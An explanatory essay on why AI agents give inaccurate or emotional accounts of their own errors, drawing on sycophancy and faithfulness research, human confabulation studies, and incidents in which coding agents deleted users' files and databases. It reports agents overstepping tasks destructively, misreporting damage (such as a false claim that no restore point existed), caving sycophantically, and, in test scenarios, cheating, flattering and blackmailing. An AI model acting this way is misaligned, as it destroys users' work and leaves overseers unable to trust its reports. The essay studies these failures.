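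Sycophancy adds to the problem. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes one form, framing sycophancy, as uncritically adopting the user's framing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that suggest how strong sycophancy is and where it comes from. Laban and colleagues found that just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. Sharma and colleagues traced such reversals to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Wang and colleagues found that a late stage of processing overrides a correct internal representation. If that also happens when a model explains a mistake, the model could have the right information and still give the wrong explanation.

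Newer models can resist this pressure much better, though they differ widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student solutions to engineering problems, each with a question in which the student claimed the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 96.5%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 56.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 46.5%. Some of the low scores reflect problems the models could not solve. On problems they had solved, proprietary models still rejected the correct work 12.4% of the time, and models with publicly available parameters 34.6%. However, the models were judging a student's work and could calculate the right answer from the problem, which an agent can't do when asked why it deleted a folder.

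An admission of error is not necessarily sycophantic when a user asks for it. *FIGS* (2026) distinguishes giving in without new evidence from correcting a real error after a valid challenge, and criticizes a benchmark that counts both as sycophancy. A tester can tell them apart by accusing the model of something it did not do. ChatGPT failed this test when Janelle Shane complained about its advice to hire a giraffe, which it had never given.

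Developers can't simply train models to push back more. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for rejecting false presuppositions consistently made models worse at answering questions with true ones. The fact-checking step often rejected claims because it could not verify them. An agent that did the same might deny a deletion it had carried out if the command was no longer in its context window.

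### Justifying another system's mistakes

A request for an explanation can have this effect even when no user expresses an opinion. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audited language models that explained the actions of a separate program, which tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. At each step, a language model received the program's estimates, the latest demand reading, the forecast and the action the program had chosen, then wrote one sentence explaining the choice.

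For each model, the researchers picked 20 steps at which the program had moved generation in the wrong direction although a better option was available. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 wrong actions, and a Gemini model justified 19. In one case, the program lowered generation when the forecast was higher than current demand, and Claude 3 Opus explained that the program was "anticipating a softer next-hour load".

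These were older models explaining a separate program, so the audit shows a tendency to justify the program's actions but does not test introspection. None of the models could have given the program's real reason, because they never saw the calculation behind its choice. The best answer would have been that the data they received did not support the action.

The prompt left little room for that answer. It asked the model to "explain why" the program had chosen the action, in one sentence and without the math. Raval and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds for this reason. They have not run the natural comparison, a prompt that asks whether the action fits the data. They also did not record how they selected the 20 cases, and they wrote down their exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. The figures show how a model may behave when a prompt assumes a good reason,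 but not how often it would do so when asked a neutral question.

Most questions about a model's own mistakes also assume a reason, so they may invite the same kind of answer.

### Telling a model what it chose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether models would explain a choice they had not made. The idea comes from psychology experiments by Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose between photographs of faces and the researchers secretly swapped some of the photographs before asking for reasons. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Wu found a similar result with 50 people who compared chatbot answers and noticed only 9% of the swaps.

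Wu then had 15 models choose the better of two responses and give reasons. The next message calmly congratulated the model as if it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B, saying that B tried to offer practical steps and that response A was unhelpful. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticized B as confusing.

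Most of the models did well because their earlier answer was still in the context window. Wu also ran a version in which the first answer was only a label, without reasons. In that version, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, although the label still showed which response it had picked. Three other models also did significantly worse, while six remained nearly perfect. Losing earlier reasoning can therefore make some models easier to mislead about what they did. This matters in practice for agents whose hidden reasoning disappears between turns, although Wu mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025.

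Models that reliably corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned that choice when the user stated it correctly but disagreed and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly in this way, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A model may change its mind without misreporting what it chose, so this is not evidence of false accounts of the past.

A question can also be about a choice that was never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The instruction did not fix a choice, because every run had the same transcript and the same model state. When the researchers later asked about the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When they instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability.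 A deletion differs from this game because the model did compute a command. But the model may never have settled on a reason that could be put into a sentence, in which case asking "why" would create the reason the model gives.

Models sometimes defend what they wrote before instead of giving in to the user. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer labeled as its own. The effect vanished when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that repeating a model's earlier reasoning and answer protected correct answers against wrong advice, whoever the researchers named as the source. It also kept models from correcting wrong answers after good advice. The label mattered only in the first study,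 perhaps because the second repeated the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In either case, a model may confess to an error or defend it for reasons unrelated to what caused the error.

### A tool that did nothing

A self-report that follows the facts should stay the same when only the wording around those facts changes. Szeider (2026) used this principle to test four models in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new error message. With each tool call, they had to describe their state and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

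In some runs, the models also had a tool described as clearing internal caches and restoring a "neutral processing state". The description suggested using it when the model noticed strain, but the tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the comparison runs, the same models had a neutrally described tool that only returned a message that the system was running normally. The table shows the average change in the rating from the call that used the tool to the next one.

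| Model | Tool that promised relief | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Overall, the ratings fell by 1.17 points after the models used the tool that was supposed to bring relief, though no model completed the task. Szeider then separated the tool's description from the message it returned. The description alone lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, enough to account for the whole effect. In another version, the system prompt described the language about strain as "cosmetic" and told the models to report only on task outcomes. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still dropped after they used the tool. Opus never used it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

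The ratings also depended partly on what happened in the task. In the runs with the neutral tool, they rose as rejections accumulated, by 0.75 to 2.78 points between the first ten calls and those after the fortieth. Both the events and wording that did not change them affected the ratings, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot separate the two effects.

Szeider does not claim that the models misreported their internal states. The tool's description may have changed the models' processing, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the models may have reported that change correctly. Even then, a lower rating was no evidence that the task was going better. The models gave their ratings during the task, so lost records of the past can't explain the shifts. The study concerns reports of a state rather than explanations of an error, but a user's question can supply unsupported wording,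 as the tool's description did.

### Are the tests fair?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that standard tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to language models. Many of these tests remove the words that an explanation cites and check whether the output changes. If it does not, the tester concludes that the explanation named the wrong factor. This assumes that the same input gives the same output, that similar inputs lead to similar decisions, and that each part of the input contributes independently. Language models can violate all three. They may answer the same prompt differently each time, change an answer because of a missing comma, or fill in removed information from general knowledge.

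The first problem is serious for anyone who compares single runs. Suppose an agent deletes "invoices_tmp" in one run. The tester then removes the instruction to keep the server running, and in a second run the agent asks for permission. The instruction may have affected what the agent did, or the agent may ask for permission half the time anyway.

Testers can largely solve this by comparing rates. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. Random variation cannot plausibly explain this gap. They counted an edit as changing the behavior only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as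 having no effect only if it moved the rate by at most 15.

Prompt sensitivity is harder to deal with, because an edit may change the output for reasons unrelated to the factor under test. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out unstable behaviors and edits that changed several things at once. This makes the remaining results more trustworthy, but it also excludes messy cases, which may be common among real agent failures.

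More samples do not help when either of two factors is enough to cause the error. If the name "tmp" and the nearly full disk would each have triggered the deletion alone, the deletion would still happen after removing one of them, and the test would wrongly reject an explanation that named the removed factor. A tester would have to remove each factor separately and then both together.

The objection therefore limits what a failed test can prove, but the explanations in this section's studies remain doubtful. Szeider's result does not depend on removing a supposed cause, and the neutral tool shows how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Uncertainty about a test also gives a user no reason to believe an explanation.

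Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior in open-ended answers, with mixed results. The larger of two models improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at recognizing when a planted hint had influenced its answer, while the smaller one did not improve. On more varied behaviors, the trained models' explanations helped weak outside models predict what the original model would do, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

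## Is "confabulation" the right word?

Writers have called chatbots' false accounts of themselves confabulations, lies, hallucinations and bullshit. Each word implies something about the cause, so a badly chosen one can mislead people about what went wrong and how to fix it.

Suppose the agent that deleted the scanned invoices tells its user, "The backup can't be restored." The user tries anyway and restores the files within ten minutes. The agent's statement was false, but it could be described in at least six ways.

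| Description | Implied belief | Implied intent | Access to the truth | What would fit the backup claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The backup works | To mislead | Full | A successful check of the backup, then a denial that serves some purpose |
| Bullshit | None needed | To sound right | Makes no difference | The same claim whether or not the backup works |
| Hallucination | A false perception is real | None to deceive | Distorted | An error message in the reply that no tool returned |
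| Confabulation | The invented account is true | None to deceive | Missing | No check in the log, but a story about how the deletion destroyed the backup |
| Role play | The character's, not the model's | The character's | Depends on the part | A claim that changes when the user treats the deletion as routine |
| Mistaken inference | The conclusion is true | To inform | Partial | A real "permission denied" message from the backup folder |

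### Lying and bullshit

Jason Lemkin accused Replit's agent of lying about the database it deleted. The agent had told him there was no working restore point, which was false. This was a lie only if the agent believed there was one, and nobody has published evidence that it had found a working restore point when it made the claim.

A language model might still be able to lie. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions, but they cite Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the underlying models probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Suppose an agent read that a restore point was available but wrote that there was none, and did this mainly when a restore would expose an earlier mistake. "Lie" would describe that pattern well enough for most purposes.

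The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, because the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the idea to chatbots. They call text "soft" bullshit if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit and suggest, more tentatively, that it is hard bullshit if we treat ChatGPT's design as giving it intentions. In a popular version for Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they say that a chatbot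 is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

This captures something that "lie" and "mistake" both miss. If the backup really had been broken, an agent that never checked it might have written the same sentence, which would then have been true only by luck.

But Hicks and colleagues apply "bullshit" to everything a chatbot writes because, they argue, nothing in the process ties the text to the world. This argument fits a chatbot that answers from its training better than an agent that has just tested a backup and has the result in its context window. A tester could run the invoice session twenty times with a working backup and twenty times with a broken one. If the agent wrote "can't be restored" equally often with both, the claim would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, at least in its indifference to the truth. If the agent wrote it mainly when the backup was broken, "bullshit" would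 be the wrong word for that claim, whatever the agent wrote elsewhere.

### How people explain themselves

The term "confabulation" comes from the study of people, and some of the most striking examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. According to Gazzaniga (1998), each half processes what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand.

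In the best-known test, researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snow scene to the right half. From a set of cards that both halves could see, the patient then picked a matching chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the researchers asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. As Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* explains, only the left half can talk, and it didn't know why the left hand had chosen the shovel. Researchers named the supposed source of such stories "the interpreter", which Big Think describes as a narrator that makes people feel "coherent and unified".

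Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people who have not had this operation also give wrong reasons for their choices. They asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

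In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as the reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, many more students reported being influenced than could have been.

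Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by judging what would plausibly cause it, without observing the actual cause. On this view, their explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

One of their studies works like the substitution argument. They gave 152 students a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* and cut a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so the readers' accounts of its effect were no better than guesses.

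The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also don't show that people can never report such influences accurately.

The experiment with swapped photographs, which Wu adapted for language models, adds another kind of error. *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) reprints the original 2005 paper by Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. Each of 120 people chose the more attractive face in 15 pairs, and three times a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. Participants detected 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when counting those who voiced a suspicion afterward.

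Some participants who missed a swap justified their supposed choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers found no substantial difference between explanations given after missed swaps and those for real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were. Johansson suggests that confabulation may be the norm and that truthful reporting "needs to be argued for". That goes further than the data, which show that a listener can't tell the two kinds of explanation apart by their wording but don't prove that people also invented the reasons for their real choices.

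### Are people any better?

These experiments suggest that people also invent reasons, so a fluent human explanation deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. One could defend a chatbot that invents reasons as no worse than the colleague we would otherwise ask, but that comparison doesn't make the chatbot's explanation any more reliable.

Critics of the comparison reply that people keep memories of an event and remain the same agent over time. An engineer who deleted the invoices may remember a plan she never wrote down, and her manager can ask her about it again next month. A model may be answering from text alone, including text that another model wrote.

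The reply is strongest when the user has opened a new chat, the product has switched models, or the provider has removed the earlier reasoning. The model is then in much the same position as the talking half of the patient's brain, which could see the shovel but not the snow. The reply also holds when the event the model is asked to explain never happened. ChatGPT apologized for advising a startup to hire a giraffe, though it had never done so. Most people would remember that they had never given such advice.

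The human experiments also tested a narrow kind of knowledge. The stocking shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, but they knew which pair they had picked and that they were taking part in a survey. A model in a new chat may not have even this basic information about its earlier session.

The reply is weaker in cases where people were present but their memory fails too. In a computer version of the face experiment, 20 students rated the faces after choosing between them and later had to recall their choices. They correctly recalled 92% of their choices when there had been no swap, but only 33% when they had not noticed a swap. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which people wrote essays against their own views, which changed their minds. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

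In an unbroken session, an agent also has the exact text of every command it ran, which few engineers could recite from memory. Experiments with planted words suggest that a model isn't always working from text alone, because traces of its past processing can sometimes influence what it says about an earlier output. How far the reply applies therefore depends on what the model still has from the session.

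### Does "confabulation" grant too much?

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the three popular words "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They treat these words as metaphors, which explain something by comparing it to something more familiar. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because one can't be workably mapped onto the other, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

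They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. People experience them consciously, and there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious experiences. Hallucinations also occur in perception, while a chatbot's mistakes occur in producing language. For example, the agent wasn't perceiving anything when it wrote the claim about the backup. OpenAI has used the word more narrowly, for content that is nonsensical or "untruthful in relation to certain sources". A user can check for that by comparing the reply with the tool results, but it is clearer to write that the reply contradicts the tool result.

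Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" in 2023 as a better, though still imperfect, metaphor because he saw "a creative gap-filling principle at work" in ChatGPT. Pantsar and Fabry object that this word also has several competing definitions. Edwards seems to have meant the memory version, in which a person seems to remember an event that never happened. But as far as anyone knows, chatbots don't have personal experiences to remember. Confabulation also helps people make sense of events in their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence of such a process in chatbots.

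A related objection is that people who confabulate typically believe their own stories, and chatbots may not. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots write "I" because the word is common in their training text, and so are unlikely to have first-person beliefs. If that is right, a chatbot that writes "I must have wiped the backup too" is not making a sincere mistake, because it has no such belief to express.

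These objections are strongest for ordinary factual errors, which are Pantsar and Fabry's subject. A wrong date in a history essay has little in common with a false memory. An agent's account of its own session is more like one, because the agent is asked about an earlier event, may have a gap in its record of it, and gives a plausible answer. All of this can be true of a system that has no experiences. "Confabulation" can therefore work as a description of the output, if the writer makes clear that it implies no belief. Many readers will still think of someone who sincerely believes the story, and Pantsar and Fabry worry that some won't recognize such words as metaphors.

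They recommend plain terms such as "inaccurate", "wrong" and "factually incorrect". These terms cover an agent's false claim that a backup was broken, but not a true claim by an agent that never checked. "Unsupported" covers the second case and is just as plain.

For explanations of causes, "unfaithful" is more precise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions that a faithful explanation has to meet:

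- The steps it gives must matter to the answer.
- The answer must depend on those steps.
- The explanation must include every critical cause.
- The reasoning must be sound.

The last condition, soundness, is awkward for explanations of mistakes. If an agent deleted a folder because of a bad inference, an accurate explanation has to report that inference. Barez and colleagues recognize this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. The other three conditions work well for explanations of a deletion, and testers can apply them without deciding whether the model has a mind.

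### Choosing a word for each claim

Replit's agent made two false claims about the rollback, and the same word doesn't fit both. One was that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, blamed missing internal documentation. If he was right, the agent probably made a mistaken inference, as a new employee might. Chacón Sartori describes such reasoning as abduction, which means working back from an observation to a possible cause, although several causes may fit. He borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and elegant, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that language models favor lovely explanations because developers train them to write text that people find compelling.

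The agent also said it had destroyed every version of the database. If it never looked for other versions, "confabulation" fits, because the agent filled a gap in its record with an event that hadn't happened. Requiring the agent to show the output of a check before it declares data lost might prevent such claims.

When a chatbot gives a cause for its mistake, such as "I assumed that 'tmp' meant temporary," calling the explanation "unfaithful" is justified once reruns have shown that something else caused the mistake. "Confabulation" suits a stated reason that nothing in the session supports.

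All of these words make the agent the subject of the sentence, which can hide who was responsible. Hicks and colleagues warn in Scientific American that attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its programmers and users. For example, "The agent lied about the backup" leaves out the company that let the agent report on backups without checking them.

Role play may help explain the wording of the backup claim, but it is a poor description of it, because a user who believes the claim and stops looking for a copy loses the same files whether or not the model was playing a part. Magnus and colleagues discuss a version of the idea, from Fintan Mallory, in which the user does the pretending. We can treat a chatbot's output as if it were an assertion, much as we use Orion's belt to point out part of the sky without believing in the hunter. This pretense is useful for the backup claim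 because it directs us to something we can check. If we treat "I feel terrible about this" the same way, we learn only about an imaginary speaker. Role play is the most cautious description of that sentence because it can account for the words without settling whether the model feels anything.

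## Why do agents write that they panicked or are sorry?

Several agents have described their failures in emotional terms. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" before deleting Jason Lemkin's database, and others have written of shame, carelessness or disgrace. Some agents, though, have reported serious damage in plain language.

### From "by accident" to "infinite shame"

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to move his files into a new folder. Vanlightly's *Remediation* explains that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI*, the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the change, he got what he called "a cascade of apologies". The headline of Slashdot's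 *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes one: "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". This apology describes the result fairly but doesn't mention the failed command that led to it.

Other users saw Gemini criticize itself at length that summer. PC Gamer describes a session in which it repeatedly failed to fix a bug, announced a coming "mental breakdown" and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads the product team for Google's AI Studio, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A loop explains the repetition, but not why Gemini repeated an insult to itself rather than, say, a line of code. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* notes that Google gave no further details. When a writer for Android Authority asked Gemini about these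 messages, it replied, "I am an AI without feelings or a sense of self." Its answer changed with the question, as Grok's did when it produced both an apology and a non-apology for the same image.

An apology can also contain useful information. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that an agent in Antigravity, another Google coding product, had wiped a drive. The agent wrote that it felt "infinite shame, regret, and guilt", but it also named the delete command it had used and told the user to stop using the computer. That was sensible advice because new data can overwrite deleted files.

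In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says this took 103 seconds. The agent was rebuilding a test copy of the project and had written its own cleanup script. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them, so it followed the junctions and deleted the live files. The agent then wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something," and listed the damage.

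The headline of TechRadar's *I broke something* says the agent apologized, but the words it quotes are a warning. The developer has since deleted the post, so the public account depends on press reports and an archived copy. If that account is accurate, a gap in a script explains the loss without reference to the agent's state of mind.

The clearest example of a changing tone is Claude's exchange with William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026), Claude deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, Claude's first message named the missing files, said it had deleted them "by accident",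 and asked whether Baude could restore them from Dropbox. It also reported the one wrong page number it had found. After Baude answered, "WTF", Claude wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness".

Between the two messages, Claude had learned that Baude was upset but, as far as we know, nothing new about the deletion. "Carelessness" tells us less about what went wrong than the first message did, although it sounds like a cause. Neither message explains why a task about page numbers involved deleting anything.

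### Apologies for nothing

A chatbot can apologize for something that never happened. ChatGPT apologized for giving too little weight to "opposable thumbs" when it advised Janelle Shane's startup to hire a giraffe, although it had never given that advice.

Other examples in the same AI Weirdness post suggest where such apologies get their content. Shane told ChatGPT that it had advised her to trade a cow for three beans. It apologized and blamed "Jack-style outcome optimism", which it can only have taken from *Jack and the Beanstalk*. She also asked it to explain why it had released dinosaurs in Central Park. Although she had not requested an apology, it wrote that it deeply regretted the situation and claimed that "mitigation is underway", with robotic ducks leading the dinosaurs away.

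An agent could easily write that it is restoring a backup when it has run no command to do so. A user who believed this might wait for a repair that the agent had not started.

ChatGPT apologized for its supposed radish advice, which suggests that it was not just joining in a joke. But when a model apologizes for a real event, it may describe the event correctly, as Claude did when it named the files Baude had lost.

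### Where the language comes from

The emotional language in these messages likely comes from human writing about failure, later training that rewards deference, and the tone of the user's question. The best evidence on all three is in *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026). The researchers gave nine models a task, such as a number puzzle with no solution, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the distress in each response from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as high. They measured only the language, without assuming that the models felt anything.

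After repeated rejections, the largest version of Gemma, Google's downloadable model family, showed high distress in more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations. Google's Gemini models also showed elevated distress, but every model from another developer stayed below 1%. Gemini's outbursts in 2025 therefore reflect something about Google's models in particular, and Kilpatrick's looping bug explains them only partly, at best.

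Repeated failure was enough to make Gemma express distress, even without an angry user. In the eight-turn test, the researchers only wrote messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again," yet Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. In shorter conversations, telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that failure was fine lowered the average from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5% of its responses still showed high distress. The drop is direct evidence that a user's wording affects the emotion a model expresses.

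To study the influence of human writing, Soligo and colleagues used base models, which have had no training as assistants. They took distressed responses from Gemma, cut each one off where the emotional language began, reworded it, and had other models continue it. On ordinary text questions, the base models continued with high distress in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the family. Training on text is therefore enough for a model to continue an emotional tone already in the text. Gemma's base version rarely introduced that tone itself, moving from a neutral opening to high distress in only 2% of cases.

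Gemma's assistant version did so in 6% of cases, while the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo, two other families of open models, never did. Later training had increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. This is good evidence that the later training matters, but not that rewards for deference are responsible. Soligo and colleagues couldn't tell which part of Google's training had this effect because they had no access to the details. Deference remains a plausible explanation, because rewards for agreeable answers also make models more likely to abandon correct ones. One of Gemini's responses in the study called the user "absolutely, unequivocally correct" before apologizing, which looks more like deference than despair.

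The researchers then tried to remove the distress. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. With just 280 pairs of calm and distressed responses to number puzzles, they reduced Gemma's rate of high distress from 35% to 0.3%, on text questions as well as puzzles. Its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall.

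The retrained model must have kept failing the unsolvable puzzles, but its responses were calm. How sorry a model sounds is therefore a poor guide to how badly it has failed, and users can't compare two agents by the strength of their apologies.

### Tired of waiting for a marshmallow

Instructions can also give an agent a role, and the role affects which reasons it states. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or a larger reward if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one point and end the game, or wait for two points at the end. In 84,540 games with eight models, most of them small or fairly old, the agents took the one point 14,025 times.

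Before it gave in, each agent wrote down its reasoning, and the researchers sorted these texts by the main reason given. Craving accounted for 37.4%, a weighing of costs and benefits for 34.4% and fatigue for 10.6%. But the reasons depended heavily on the age the prompt had assigned to the agent:

| Assigned role | Craving | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 53.8% | 11.6% |
| Senior | 18.7% | 63.8% |

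The agents gave reasons that suited the character, though there was no marshmallow and they had no bodies to get hungry. Those that gave in during the last six steps mentioned fatigue 19.7% of the time, as a person might after waiting a while.

One result suggests that agents' stated reasons can change without much change in their behavior. Being able to see what others had done made almost no difference to how often agents gave in. Yet those that played alone cited fatigue in 13.4% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the others. A researcher who read only the reasons might conclude that waiting alone is more exhausting for an agent.

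The results don't prove that the reasons were false. The agents wrote them just before deciding, so the text about craving may have helped cause the decision. In a quarter of the conditions, the prompt had told the agent that it craved the treat, so an agent that repeated this may have been naming a real influence. Bogdanov and colleagues study the reasons as behavior and make no claim about what caused the choice.

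Still, an assistant that has just lost someone's files also has a role, and people in that position tend to say that they panicked, were careless or feel terrible. Coding agents rarely report feelings that don't fit that role, such as hunger.

### Emotion patterns that change behavior

Research at Anthropic suggests that emotional language may be more than style. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activations linked to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with each emotion and extracted a pattern from its activations, much as Jack Lindsey, who also worked on this study, had done for "bread".

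The patterns respond to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, the researchers gave Claude a message from a user who had taken a painkiller and felt great. When they raised the dose in the message from safe to dangerous, the pattern for terror became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The pattern for "afraid" also made certain words more likely, especially "panic".

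Changing the patterns also changed what the model did. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and calculated a chess-style rating for each one. Adding the pattern for "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The patterns also affected how often Claude cheated on tasks, flattered users or blackmailed people in test scenarios. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Finds Emotion-Like Signals in Claude That Can Drive Cheating Under Pressure*, strengthening "desperate" increased the cheating and blackmail, and weakening it reduced them.

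Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply Claude feels anything. They also found no lasting mood in Claude's activity. The patterns mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, although Claude can draw on earlier ones. In one experiment, the pattern for "loving" became more active just before Claude's reply, whatever the user's mood, which suggests Claude was preparing a caring answer.

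Even if researchers found a strong "guilty" pattern while Claude was apologizing to Baude for its carelessness, the pattern could belong only to the reply. The researchers could not tell from it what had been active when Claude deleted the files.

### Could "panicked" ever be the cause?

"Panicked" could in principle be a reasonable description of one cause of an agent's mistake, even if the agent felt no fear. This would be the case if a pattern for fear or desperation was active when the agent wrote a delete command, and the agent probably would not have written the command without it.

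A developer could test this by restoring the system to the moment before the command and rerunning the agent many times. Suppose the agent deletes the scanned invoices in 60 of 100 unchanged reruns. The developer could then weaken the fear pattern while the agent is deciding what to do, and in other reruns weaken an unrelated pattern by the same amount.

| Change inside the model | Deletions if panic contributed | Deletions if it did not |
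|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Weaker fear pattern | Clearly fewer than 60 | About 60 |
| Weaker unrelated pattern | About 60 | About 60 |

The unrelated pattern is a control, like the unrelated word in Lindsey's experiment. Strengthening the fear pattern would be less informative, because if this led to more deletions, it would show that panic can cause them but not that it caused this deletion.

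The agent's statement that it panicked would need another test, because it might be true by coincidence. The developer would keep the transcript the same, vary only the strength of the fear pattern when the agent ran the command, and then ask why it deleted the folder. If the agent wrote "I panicked" more often when the pattern had been strong, its report would depend on its earlier state. If the pattern made no difference, the agent would be repeating what people usually say after such mistakes. Replit has published neither kind of test.

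Calm language wouldn't rule out panic in this functional sense. Particle.news reports that the desperation pattern sometimes led Claude to cut corners without sounding stressed. In Gemma, expression and internal activity seem more closely linked. When Soligo and colleagues trained it to respond calmly, signs of negative emotion in its middle layers also decreased.

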